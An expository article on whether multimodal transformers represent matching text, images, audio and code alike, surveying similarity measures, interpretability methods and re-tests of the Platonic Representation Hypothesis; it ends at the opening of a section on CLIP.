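# Whether multimodal transformers represent the same meaning alike across text, images, audio and code

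## What it means for a model to represent two inputs alike

A multimodal transformer is a neural network that processes several types of data, such as text, images and sound, with one set of learned weights. It turns every input into lists of numbers, called vectors, and updates them many times before it produces an answer. A photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" start out as quite different vectors. Researchers have so far found conflicting evidence on whether these vectors become similar somewhere inside the model.

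Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, describe two ways a model could handle such different inputs. It could keep a separate region of its vector space for each data type (including code and arithmetic as well as modalities such as text, images and audio). Or it could map everything into one shared space, where inputs with the same meaning lie near each other, and do most of its processing there. If pictures of dogs and sentences about dogs produce the same vectors, the model might be able to apply a skill it learned from text to images. Results conflict partly because researchers use the word "similar" in three senses.

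### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model first splits its input into tokens, such as short words, parts of longer words, digits and punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is fixed, with about 262,000 tokens in the models that Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes. The model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. The embeddings of the input's tokens pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, so the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

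A token's hidden state is the vector that a transformer holds for it after a given layer. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model has 48 layers and hidden states of 3,840 numbers, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026). A ten-token sentence therefore produces 480 hidden states in this model. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small model has 42 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, a model multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to give every vocabulary entry a score, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

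A claim that two inputs have similar vectors has to name a layer and a position. Attention in these models mostly runs backwards, so a token can draw only on the tokens before it. Because only the last token has had access to the whole input, Wu and colleagues use its hidden state to represent a sentence. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, average over the word's own tokens because they study early layers, where the information has not yet moved to other positions. For an image, they take a weighted average over its patches. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out that when the image comes before the question, the image's hidden states do not depend on the question, because attention runs only backwards.

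### How images, sound and code reach the first layer

Code and arithmetic are already text, so they need no extra components, but the tokenizer affects how the model receives them. Gemma 4's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits and preserves whitespace, so "512" becomes three tokens and a Python program keeps its indentation. Images and audio have no tokens of their own, and developers feed them to a transformer in three ways.

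Adapter-based models use an existing network that already handles the other modality. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe the steps for images in *LatentLens*. A pretrained vision encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, one per patch. A projection, often a single matrix or a very small network, converts each vector to the length of the language model's embeddings. The model then places the converted vectors before the text embeddings and runs them all through its layers. This can work even when only the projection is trained. Krojer and colleagues trained a three-layer projection, left the encoder and language model unchanged, and obtained models whose captions scored 6.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL, a finished commercial-grade model. Adapter-based models process sound in the same way. The two smallest Gemma 4 models, for example, have a 305-million-parameter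 audio encoder that processes a recording in 40-millisecond steps.

In such a model, a separate encoder network processes each image before it reaches layer 1 of the language model, and that encoder may have learned from text. CLIP, a widely used encoder, learned by matching images with captions, whereas DINOv2 learned from images alone. If image and text vectors resemble each other in the first layers, the similarity may come partly from the encoder.

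Early-fusion models train on mixed tokens from the start. A separate tokenizer converts images and sounds into codes from a fixed list, and these codes join the pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. *Emu3* (2024) trained a single transformer from scratch on text, image and video tokens in this form. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on an open Swiss model family, describes an image tokenizer that replaces each block of 16 by 16 pixels with one of 131,072 codes, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. Each second of sound becomes 40 tokens. Xu and colleagues compare such an image to a page in a foreign language that the transformer has yet to learn. The image tokenizer learned only to reconstruct pixels, so its code for a patch of fur has no built-in connection to the word "fur", and the transformer has to learn that connection. Although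 Apertus 1.5 uses the early-fusion input format, it did not train on mixed tokens from the start, because its developers added images and sound to models that had already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text.

Encoder-free models drop both the encoder and the list of codes. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 cuts an image into squares of 48 by 48 pixels, and one matrix multiplication converts the 6,912 colour values of each square into a vector of the embedding's length. It also uses a single projection for sound, applied to 640 samples (40 milliseconds) of the raw waveform at a time. Google DeepMind's image projection has 35 million parameters, while the encoder in its larger models has 550 million. Without an encoder, the transformer's own layers must recognise objects from raw pixels. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) reports that, within the range it measured, encoder-free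 models needed more training compute than encoder-based ones to reach the same loss on multimodal data, though it predicts that they will catch up with more compute.

The names for these designs are not settled. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into late, mid and early fusion by how deeply the modalities mix. In that scheme, adapter-based models fall under both late and mid fusion, and the definition of early fusion is broad enough to include encoder-free models.

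### How far two inputs can mean the same

Every experiment on this question needs pairs of inputs with the same meaning, and some pairs fit that description much better than others. Arithmetic expressions come closest. For example, "5+3" and "five plus three" contain the same numbers in the same order, with the same operation. Wu and colleagues assembled 1,123 such pairs. They separated these from 13,293 pairs of different expressions with the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six", and from about 1.25 million pairs with different values. This separation is useful because "the meaning" of a sum could be the expression or its result, and a model might represent inputs alike when one of these matches but not when the other does.

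A professional translation also matches its source almost exactly in meaning, apart from tone and the occasional ambiguity the translator had to resolve. A recording and its transcript share every word, but the recording also conveys the speaker's voice, accent and mood. Code and its description differ in another way, because many different programs fit a description like "sort the list".

An image and its caption match only roughly. The caption "a dog on a beach" leaves out the breed, the weather and where the dog stands in the frame, and it fits many other photographs equally well. Longer captions leave out less, but even in the dataset that Krojer and colleagues used for training, where captions average 167 words and nine sentences per image, a viewer could still add details. A model that represented meaning perfectly would therefore give an image and its caption somewhat different vectors.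 If translations score higher than image–caption pairs, the reason may be that translations are closer in meaning, not that the model handles images differently. A fairer baseline for images would be the similarity between captions that two people wrote for the same photograph.

### Three senses of similarity

Closeness means that two inputs have nearby vectors in the same space. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

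cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions; their lengths make no difference. Wu and colleagues state closeness as a comparison. Let x and y be a matching pair from two data types, and let u be an unrelated input of the same type as y. Closeness then requires that

sim(h(x), h(y)) > sim(h(x), h(u)),

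where h is the hidden state at a chosen layer. The test makes sense only inside one space. Two models that developers trained separately have no common coordinates, and the seventeenth number in a hidden state of one has nothing to do with the seventeenth number in the other.

Matching structure is a property of whole sets of inputs. To compare a hundred images with their hundred captions, a researcher computes how similar each image is to every other image, does the same for the captions, and compares the two tables. The structures match if both tables show the same pattern of similarities, with the wolf near the dog and far from the car, for example. Because only the tables are compared, the two sets can come from different models, and their vectors can have different numbers of dimensions. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues,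 2025) explains that one of the most common scores for this comparison stays the same when one set is rotated or rescaled. Two sets can therefore get a perfect score while lying far apart.

Interchangeability means that a representation from one data type can replace one from another without changing how the model behaves. To test it, a researcher replaces the hidden state for the word "dog" with the one the model formed from a picture of a dog, then checks whether the model behaves the same. A weaker version permits a conversion step. In stitching experiments, researchers join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a simple trained layer. Lu and colleagues describe a case where a single layer of this kind (one matrix multiplication plus a constant) was enough to closely match the inner representations of image networks that had the same design but different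 random starting values.

None of these properties guarantees the next. Points on a number line show that closeness doesn't guarantee matching structure. Put the words dog, wolf and car at 0, 2 and 20, and the images of a dog, a wolf and a car at −8, 10 and 12. Each image is nearest to its own word, and each word is nearest to its own image, so every item passes the comparison test for closeness. But the structures don't match, because the wolf is 2 away from the dog and 18 from the car among the words, and 18 from the dog and 2 from the car among the images. The structures would have to match if each image coincided with its word, but the test only requires each item to be nearer to its counterpart than to the alternatives.

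Two sets of vectors can have the same structure without being interchangeable. If a model's image vectors were its text vectors rotated by a quarter turn, the distances and angles within each set would be identical. But the model's later layers have fixed weights that respond to particular directions, so they would respond differently to the rotated vectors. Interchangeable vectors also need not be close together, because later layers might convert two distant vectors into the same output. Closeness, matching structure and interchangeability therefore need separate tests, and papers that claim "shared representations" have often tested only one.

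### A worked example with four vectors

Suppose a model has hidden states of only three numbers, and produces these four:

- text dog: (5, 0, 1)
- text car: (5, 0, −1)
- image dog: (0, 5, 1)
- image car: (0, 5, −1)

The first number is large for all text and the second for all images. Only the third depends on meaning, and it is 1 for dogs and −1 for cars. All four vectors have the same length, √26, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 26. The cosine between text dog and text car is (25 − 1)/26, or 0.92.

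| Pair | Raw cosine | Cosine after subtracting each modality's mean |
|---|---|---|
| text dog and text car | 0.92 | −1 |
| text dog and image dog | 0.04 | 1 |
| text dog and image car | −0.04 | −1 |

This model places the word "dog" closer to a picture of a dog than to a picture of a car, but only by a tiny margin, with similarities of 0.04 and −0.04. The raw values alone would suggest that the model distinguishes text from images and hardly registers what either is about, because it represents the word "dog" almost identically to the word "car" and almost unrelatedly to the picture of a dog.

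Centring reveals what the text and image vectors share. The mean of the two text vectors is (5, 0, 0) and the mean of the two image vectors is (0, 5, 0). Subtracting each mean from the vectors in its modality leaves (0, 0, 1) for both dogs and (0, 0, −1) for both cars. This removes a small version of the modality gap, the separation of image and text vectors into different regions of a shared space, which researchers have found in real models such as CLIP.

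Hidden states in real language models have the same problem. Wybitul and colleagues explain that each one contains a large component common to all words, which dominates every cosine similarity unless the vectors are centred. They centre their text vectors by subtracting the average over 100 assorted words. Images have a different common component, so for image vectors they subtract the average patch of a plain grey picture. Wu and colleagues correct the score instead of the vectors. At each layer, they subtract the average similarity of non-matching pairs from that of matching pairs, which in the example would give 0.04 − (−0.04), or about 0.08.

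Centring cannot make unrelated representations agree. If the image vectors stored the difference between dog and car in a fourth coordinate that text never used, the centred cosine between the image and text vectors for dog would be 0. However, the researcher performs the subtraction, and the model may not. Its later layers receive the original vectors, including the gap between modalities. Closeness after centring therefore shows that the two modalities share a direction, but not whether later layers use it.

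A similarity score can only be interpreted against a baseline of non-matching pairs. A cosine of 0.9 between images and their captions would be unimpressive if images scored 0.89 with the wrong captions, and a cosine of 0.04 can be informative if the wrong captions reliably score lower. The baseline has to come from the same two data types and the same layer, because typical scores can differ across both. It also matters how different the non-matching pairs are. If a caption about a dog scores higher with its own image than with a picture of a car, this shows that the model can tell dogs from cars across modalities. To show that it connects the caption with that particular dog, the baseline must contain other dogs.

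### Reading and altering hidden states

Similarity scores measure how much two representations have in common and give no account of what it is. Researchers have other instruments for that.

The logit lens reads a middle-layer hidden state as words by applying the model's own output layer to it. A model normally computes its output as softmax(O h), where h is the last hidden state, O is the output matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The lens replaces h with the hidden state from an earlier layer, such as layer 10 or 20, and needs no training. In *Encoded but Unused*, the image tokens that cover a plate yield nothing informative in the early layers, but yield "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. This is good evidence that the hidden state lies near the vectors for fitting words. The words have to fit the image to count as evidence, because many multimodal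 models have only text in their output vocabulary, so the lens would return some word for any image. The word may also be the one the model expects next rather than a description of the token. When the lens returns no fitting words, that is much weaker evidence that the meaning is absent. The output layer is suited to the last layer, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns that the top-ranked words for early layers are hard to trust. The lens evidently misses much of the meaning, because Krojer and colleagues found more by comparing image tokens with a large store of hidden states from ordinary phrases. Across 15 vision-language models (VLMs, which take images and text and produce text), their method gave interpretable descriptions for 68 per cent of image tokens, against 24 per cent with the logit lens, with GPT-5 as the judge.

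A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that maps a hidden state to a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Each entry in the list corresponds to a feature, and the full set of features is called a dictionary. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the number of active features. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at which inputs activate it. One that responds to the word "dog", its French translation and photographs of dogs would be a candidate for a concept that the model represents alike across data types. But the dictionary depends on the SAE's training as well as on the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of models, lists the known faults: features that never activate, duplicates, a concept that splits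 into several narrower features or is absorbed into another, and dictionaries that change with the random starting values. Separate features for written and photographed dogs may therefore reflect a split in the dictionary rather than in the model. A feature's label also depends on which examples the researcher searched, and Wybitul and colleagues caution that this can introduce biases and confounders. Even if a well-labelled feature responds to both text and images, that correlation does not establish that the model's later layers use the feature.

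Steering and patching address that last point by changing the hidden state and observing the output. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the hidden state. The vector may be the centred hidden state of a word such as "Jupiter", or the average difference between the hidden states of many prompts that mention a subject and matching prompts that do not. If a vector from text shifts the model's answers about an image as expected, the later layers respond to it for both text and images. In patching, the researcher replaces the hidden state with one from another run. Harwath and colleagues, for example, pass a question, an image and a recording separately through a model's lower layers, join the resulting hidden states and let the upper layers continue from there. They then compare the answers with those from an ordinary run. Only experiments of this type bear directly on interchangeability.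 They need controls, such as a vector of equal length for an unrelated concept, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output. A success shows that the altered state can produce the effect, but not that the model normally reaches its answer that way. A failure is even harder to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, the wrong token position or too small a vector.

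## Vision and language models trained separately

Researchers can test whether a vision model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text have matching structure by checking whether photographs that are neighbours in the vision model have captions that are neighbours in the language model. They compare neighbours within each model because the distance between a representation in one model and a representation in the other is undefined. These pairs of models are a useful starting point because nobody trained them to match, so any match must come from the data or from the way neural networks learn.

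### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are becoming more alike in how they represent data, even when they differ in design, training objective and modality. They propose that this trend leads to "a shared statistical model of reality", meaning a representation of which events occur in the world, how often, and which occur together. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. The hypothesis is that pictures and sentences are like shadows of one world, and that larger models recover that world more accurately.

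Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on more tasks and more data leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models can also express more functions, so if a best representation exists, two large models are more likely to come near it than two small ones. Finally, neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size. Without it, two very large models could fit the same data in different and needlessly complicated ways.

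These reasons apply most directly to models of the same modality. Extending them to images and text requires the further assumption that pictures and sentences contain the same information, which Huh and colleagues state openly in a mathematical version of the argument. Their idealised world is a sequence of separate events. Every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and no two events share either. A model receives pairs of observations and learns to distinguish those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best solution makes the dot product of two vectors equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

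PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other. If dogs and leads each make up 1 per cent of observations, chance alone would put them together in 0.01 per cent of pairs. If they actually occur together in 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. Because each picture corresponds to one sentence, the probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. A vision model and a language model would therefore arrive at the same table of dot products, so their representations would have the same structure, but the vectors themselves could be entirely different and need not be close to each other.

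They tested this on colours. They counted how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, then arranged the colours so that those with high PMI lay close together. The result roughly resembled both the arrangement of language models' vectors for colour words and a standard map of how people perceive colour.

Real pictures and sentences violate the one-to-one assumption. Huh and colleagues cite a total solar eclipse, which is hard to convey in words, and the statement "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no picture can convey. They suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which representations match only up to a limit set by the information the two inputs share and each model's capacity. Their preliminary test fits this version, because longer and more detailed captions made the representations of language and vision models match more closely.

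*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across modalities but calls the Platonic interpretation "unmotivated", because the proposed endpoint is not a representation and so representations could not converge to it. Similarity scores cannot settle this dispute, since they can show that two models resemble each other more than before but not that both resemble reality.

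### Three scores for matching structure

The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. For n image–caption pairs, let N_A(i) be the k nearest neighbours of image i among the images, and N_B(i) the k nearest neighbours of caption i among the captions. Then

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose there are six items: a dog, a wolf, a cat, a sofa, a car and a bus. Suppose also that k is 2, so each item's two nearest neighbours are compared. In the vision model, the dog's nearest neighbours are the wolf and the cat. In the language model they are the cat and the sofa, perhaps because all three appear in sentences about homes. Only the cat is on both lists, so the dog scores 0.5. If the other five items also have one shared neighbour each, the models score 0.5 overall.

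This is barely better than chance. The dog has five possible neighbours, which form ten pairs. If the language model's pair were chosen at random, one of the ten would share both members with the vision model's pair, six would share one, and three would share none. The average score would be (1 + 6 × 0.5)/10, or 0.4. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the chance level is k/(n − 1) in general. With 1,024 items and k = 10 it falls to about 0.01, so the same score means much more in a large collection than in a small one.

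Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the full tables of similarities for the images and the captions. Each entry is the dot product of two centred vectors. With K and L as the two tables,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (|K| |L|)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and |K| is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. CKA is thus the cosine similarity of the two tables, treated as long lists of numbers.

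Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses only the order of the distances. The researcher ranks all pairs of images from most to least similar, ranks the corresponding pairs of captions, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. A set of 1,024 items has 523,776 pairs, and each counts equally.

Two models can score high on one similarity measure and low on another. CKA depends mostly on the few directions in which the vectors vary most, so two models can get a high CKA by separating animals from vehicles in the same way. RSA also depends on whether the less similar pairs come in the same order in both models. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are in each neighbourhood, not on the distances between them.

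### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first tested 78 vision models on 19 image classification tasks. Models that did well on more of the tasks were more similar to one another than the weak models were. To compare vision models with language models, they took 1,024 images with their captions from WIT, a dataset built from Wikipedia. They passed the captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and the images through vision models of several sizes and kinds, including DINOv2. At each layer, they represented each image by one vector and each caption by the average of its token vectors. They computed the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 for every pair of layers and kept the highest.

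The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP, which learned from captions as well as images, matched language models better than the other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training on image classification alone. Language models that matched DINOv2 more closely also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

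The highest score was 0.16, about sixteen times chance, but an image and its caption still shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference between the models.

Huh and colleagues' result depended on the similarity score and on how they extracted a representation of the caption. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even within one modality. They defend their preference for comparing nearest neighbours by arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but the best-known evidence for the hypothesis therefore comes from a score chosen partly because CKA had shown so little. Taking the hidden state of the caption's last token gave no strong signal. When they instead used a prompt that presented the text as an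 image's caption and asked what the image was of, the last token gave a trend similar to averaging over tokens, with slightly lower scores. A text-only model's match with vision models thus depends partly on what it is prompted to do with the caption.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence across modalities and model designs "overwhelming", though it also notes that similarity scores are inconsistent with one another. Results were more mixed in three re-tests from the same year.

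### Calibrating scores against shuffled captions

Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. One cause is width, the number of dimensions in each vector. When random vectors have many more dimensions than there are samples, they are nearly at right angles to one another. The table of their dot products then has large values on the diagonal, where each vector is multiplied by itself, and values near zero elsewhere. Two unrelated models both produce a table like this, so CKA rates them as similar. For independent random vectors with d dimensions and n samples, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). That is 0.5 when d equals n and 0.89 when d is eight times n, the highest ratio in the comparison of vision and language models. Real vectors are less evenly spread than random ones, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

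Depth can also raise the score, because deeper models offer more pairs of layers to search for the best match. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above a typical one. Stronger language models tend to be both wider and deeper, so either effect could look like convergence.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeat the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. Many such shuffles show what scores the procedure gives when there is nothing to find. They take the value that only 5 per cent of these scores exceed as a threshold τ, and convert the real score s to

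calibrated score = max( (s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0 )

Suppose two models have a CKA of 0.40, and shuffled captions give a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated score is 0.10/0.70, or 0.14. A mutual k-nearest-neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 also calibrates to 0.14. The raw CKA is much higher than the raw neighbour score because most of it is the chance level.

They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image-text pairs from Wikipedia and following the original procedure. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the ranking of language models by capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score kept a correlation of about 0.85. A version of CKA that emphasises nearby items showed no match after calibration, which suggests that the models have the same items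 as neighbours but at different distances. For video, the neighbour score rose with language-model capability only when the video encoder was large enough.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are neighbours. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, because two models that assign the same similarities between items also give each item the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold. They report a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence and do not claim to have disproved it.

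### A gallery of 15 million items

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how local these neighbourhoods are. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1 per cent. In such a small collection, a photograph of a car may have a bus among its nearest neighbours because there are few other cars, and its caption may have the same neighbour for the same reason. With millions of items to choose from, the vision model might place the photograph next to other cars in the same pose, and the language model might place the caption next to captions about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but the two models' neighbours would no longer match.

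They kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery, the collection from which each model's neighbours are drawn, first to one million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a dataset of captioned web images. For DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. In the examples they inspected, most of the matches remaining in the large galleries were near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

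When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the gallery size, keeping it at n/100, the score remained stable. The models agreed on the nearest 1 per cent of items, but not on which items within that group were closest. This explains why the neighbour score held up after calibration, since Gröger and colleagues also used ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1 per cent. Their "local" result and the coarse similarity that Koepke and colleagues found are probably the same thing.

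Same-modality comparisons suggest that the image–text score did not fall simply because picking the same ten items out of millions is hard for any two models. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA scored between 0.59 and 0.62 at every gallery size up to one million, and two sizes of DINOv2 scored between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP, which have different training methods and data, matched less well but were still much more stable than the image–text pairs. Same-modality scores fell by a factor of two at most, while the image–text score fell by a factor of 50 over the same range.

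Short Wikipedia captions describe little of the image, which might also have explained the fall in scores. Koepke and colleagues had a Gemini model write a new description of about 500 words for each of the million Wikipedia images. Scores were higher at every gallery size but still fell as the gallery grew. The pattern was the same with other vision and language models, and when the researchers searched for the best layers at each gallery size.

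Koepke and colleagues found the same pattern for video and sound in smaller tests with 100,000 items each. The score fell when k was fixed and held steady when k was n/100. Stronger language models matched the video encoder slightly better than weaker ones did, but they matched the audio encoder no better. The researchers suggest that the audio captions may have been too brief to reveal a trend.

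In a separate test, Koepke and colleagues dropped the assumption that every image has one caption. One dataset had 12 generated images for each text, and another had 11 generated captions for each image. As they added images for the same text, the neighbour score with k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012. Adding captions for the same image lowered it from 0.110 to 0.008. CKA and RSA barely changed on the same vectors. The neighbour score dropped because of how it works. If twelve pictures illustrate one sentence, each picture's nearest neighbours are the other eleven, while the sentence's nearest neighbours are other sentences. The researchers therefore treat the drop as a defect of the test, not as evidence that the models differ. Multiple captions are also common in real data, and about a quarter of the images in WIT have more than one.

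The results from large galleries count more heavily against the strong version of the Platonic hypothesis than the weaker one. Under the strong version, both models have the same table of similarities, so their neighbours should match at every scale, and they clearly don't. The weaker version allows for a limit on the match, set by the information that images and text share. It is consistent with the results only if that limit is low for detail. The results with 500-word captions suggest that missing information doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

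### Newer language models and cleaner captions

The hypothesis also predicts that better language models will match vision models more closely. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They fitted a line relating capability to the match with the vision model DINOv2 for the language models from the 2024 study, then used R² to measure how well it predicted the match for newer models. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the newer models' average, and negative for worse ones. When they measured capability by four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, because the match with DINOv2 had stopped rising. The predictions were better when they measured capability by HellaSwag (0.30) or by text prediction on Wikipedia articles (0.49), which are closer to what language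 models train on.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the captions were affecting the results. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, on several datasets, using 1,024 pairs and k = 10 for each. For each dataset, they computed the correlation between the neighbour score and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

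| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy (r) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| WIT: short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| CC3M: short, machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DOCCI: long and detailed, human-written | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about 10 per cent | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The trend was strongest on DOCCI, where calibration did not change the correlation. It also persisted with shortened captions, so length alone cannot explain it. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the trend appears only when captions are clean and visually informative. The captions may have been shortened less than their label suggests. In the printed example, a description of a teddy bear shrinks from about 177 words to 35, nearer 20 per cent of its original length, and still mentions the bear's hat, its bow and the objects beside it.

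Accuracy on ARC, a set of science questions, correlated even more strongly with the DOCCI scores, at 0.73. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, did not correlate significantly. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC depend on knowledge about the world that images also reflect, while arithmetic has less to do with what things look like. If so, similarity to a vision model is a poor measure of general capability.

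The two studies therefore disagree on whether stronger language models still match vision models better. Caption quality explains much of the disagreement. Herbst and colleagues also found a fairly weak trend on the Wikipedia captions, and Koepke and colleagues have evidence that these captions are poor. When they compared language models with one another, RSA for a pair from different families was only 0.75 on the original captions, while language models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the Gemini descriptions of the same images. If a caption is so unclear that two language models represent it differently, neither can match a vision model well, and any advantage of the stronger one may not show.

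Some of the disagreement comes from different statistical methods. Koepke and colleagues asked whether newer models continue a line fitted to older ones. Herbst and colleagues computed one correlation across a set that includes older models such as BLOOMZ and the first LLaMA, which could be positive even if the newest models had levelled off. A correlation of 0.66 also leaves more than half of the variation unexplained, and several of the 21 models come from the same families, so they are not fully independent. The DOCCI result shows that better language models tend to match DINOv3 more closely on good captions, but not that the trend will continue at its original rate.

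There is no disagreement about gallery size. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, except in checks with other values of k and smaller galleries, and they cite the finding that scores fall in larger galleries. The trend they report is in coarse similarity. The experiment with a million rewritten captions showed that clean captions did not restore the fine-grained match.

### How far the match falls short

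Comparing two models of the same modality gives a more demanding baseline than chance. On the Wikipedia pairs, Herbst and colleagues found a highest score of 0.143 between the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.538 between two vision models and about 0.5 between two language models. The best match between vision and language was in the later layers, at layer 21 of DINOv3 and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, but never in the final one.

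Better captions raise the cross-modal scores. Text-embedding models are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Paired with vision models, they scored above 0.3 on DOCCI and on COCO, a dataset with short human-written captions. CLIP's own image and text encoders scored 0.317 on COCO and 0.292 on DOCCI, slightly below the best separately trained pairs. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, a newer model trained on images and text together, scored 0.407 on COCO and 0.445 on DOCCI.

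Models trained separately can outscore CLIP because the neighbour score measures matching structure, whereas CLIP's training rewards closeness between an image and its own caption. With CLIP, a user can search a collection of photographs by comparing a text vector directly with the image vectors. DINOv3 and a text-embedding model have no shared space, so their vectors cannot be compared this way, however similar their neighbourhoods are.

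Koepke and colleagues made a similar comparison with CKA and RSA, using Gemini captions of different lengths for images from ImageNet, which is sorted into 1,000 classes. After calibration, the cross-modal scores were 83 to 92 per cent of the scores between vision models with CKA, but only 51 to 58 per cent with RSA. Longer captions raised the cross-modal scores up to a length between 100 and 250 words and made little difference after that. Language models matched each other closely at every length, so the captions evidently contained detail that the language models represented consistently.

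When each model's vectors were reduced to the three directions of greatest variation, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75, compared with 0.55 when all directions were kept. The additional directions were not just noise, because adding them brought each model's reduced vectors closer to its own full ordering, and RSA between models of the same modality barely fell. Images and text seem to produce the same broad layout, but the details differ from model to model.

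Herbst and colleagues needed more directions to preserve the neighbour score. It was largely unchanged when they compressed the language models' vectors, which had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions, to about 100, but it collapsed under very strong compression. Three directions may be enough to put most pairs of items in roughly the right order, but too few to identify an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024.

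Koepke and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is mainly in the fine ordering within categories, but their figures only partly support this. When they computed RSA separately inside each ImageNet class, the cross-modal scores reached 77 to 85 per cent of the level between vision models, a much smaller shortfall than for all images together. When they averaged each class into a single vector, the cross-modal score was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. There is therefore a gap both within and between classes, and each is smaller than the gap in the overall ordering. The mismatch may lie partly in how vision and language models weigh differences within a class against differences between classes.

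None of these scores measures whether the representations are interchangeable. Huh and colleagues cite a more direct experiment, in which Merullo and colleagues connected a vision model to a language model through a single linear projection and obtained good captions and answers to questions about images. But this is weak evidence for matching structure, since Koepke and colleagues cite work by Smith and colleagues (2025) in which networks behaved compatibly although their inner representations were misaligned. Huh and colleagues expect a conversion between the two kinds of vectors to be easy to learn, with paired images and text mainly reducing the number of examples needed. They do not expect a text-only model to process raw images straight away.

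## CLIP and the gap between its image and text embeddings

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI trained together on captioned images. Although the two encoders share one space, training left a modality gap between their outputs, and an image usually lies closer to an unrelated image than to its own caption. The model can still pick out the right caption from thousands. (An embedding, in this section, is the single vector that an encoder outputs for a whole image or text, not the vector for one token.)

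### Contrastive training

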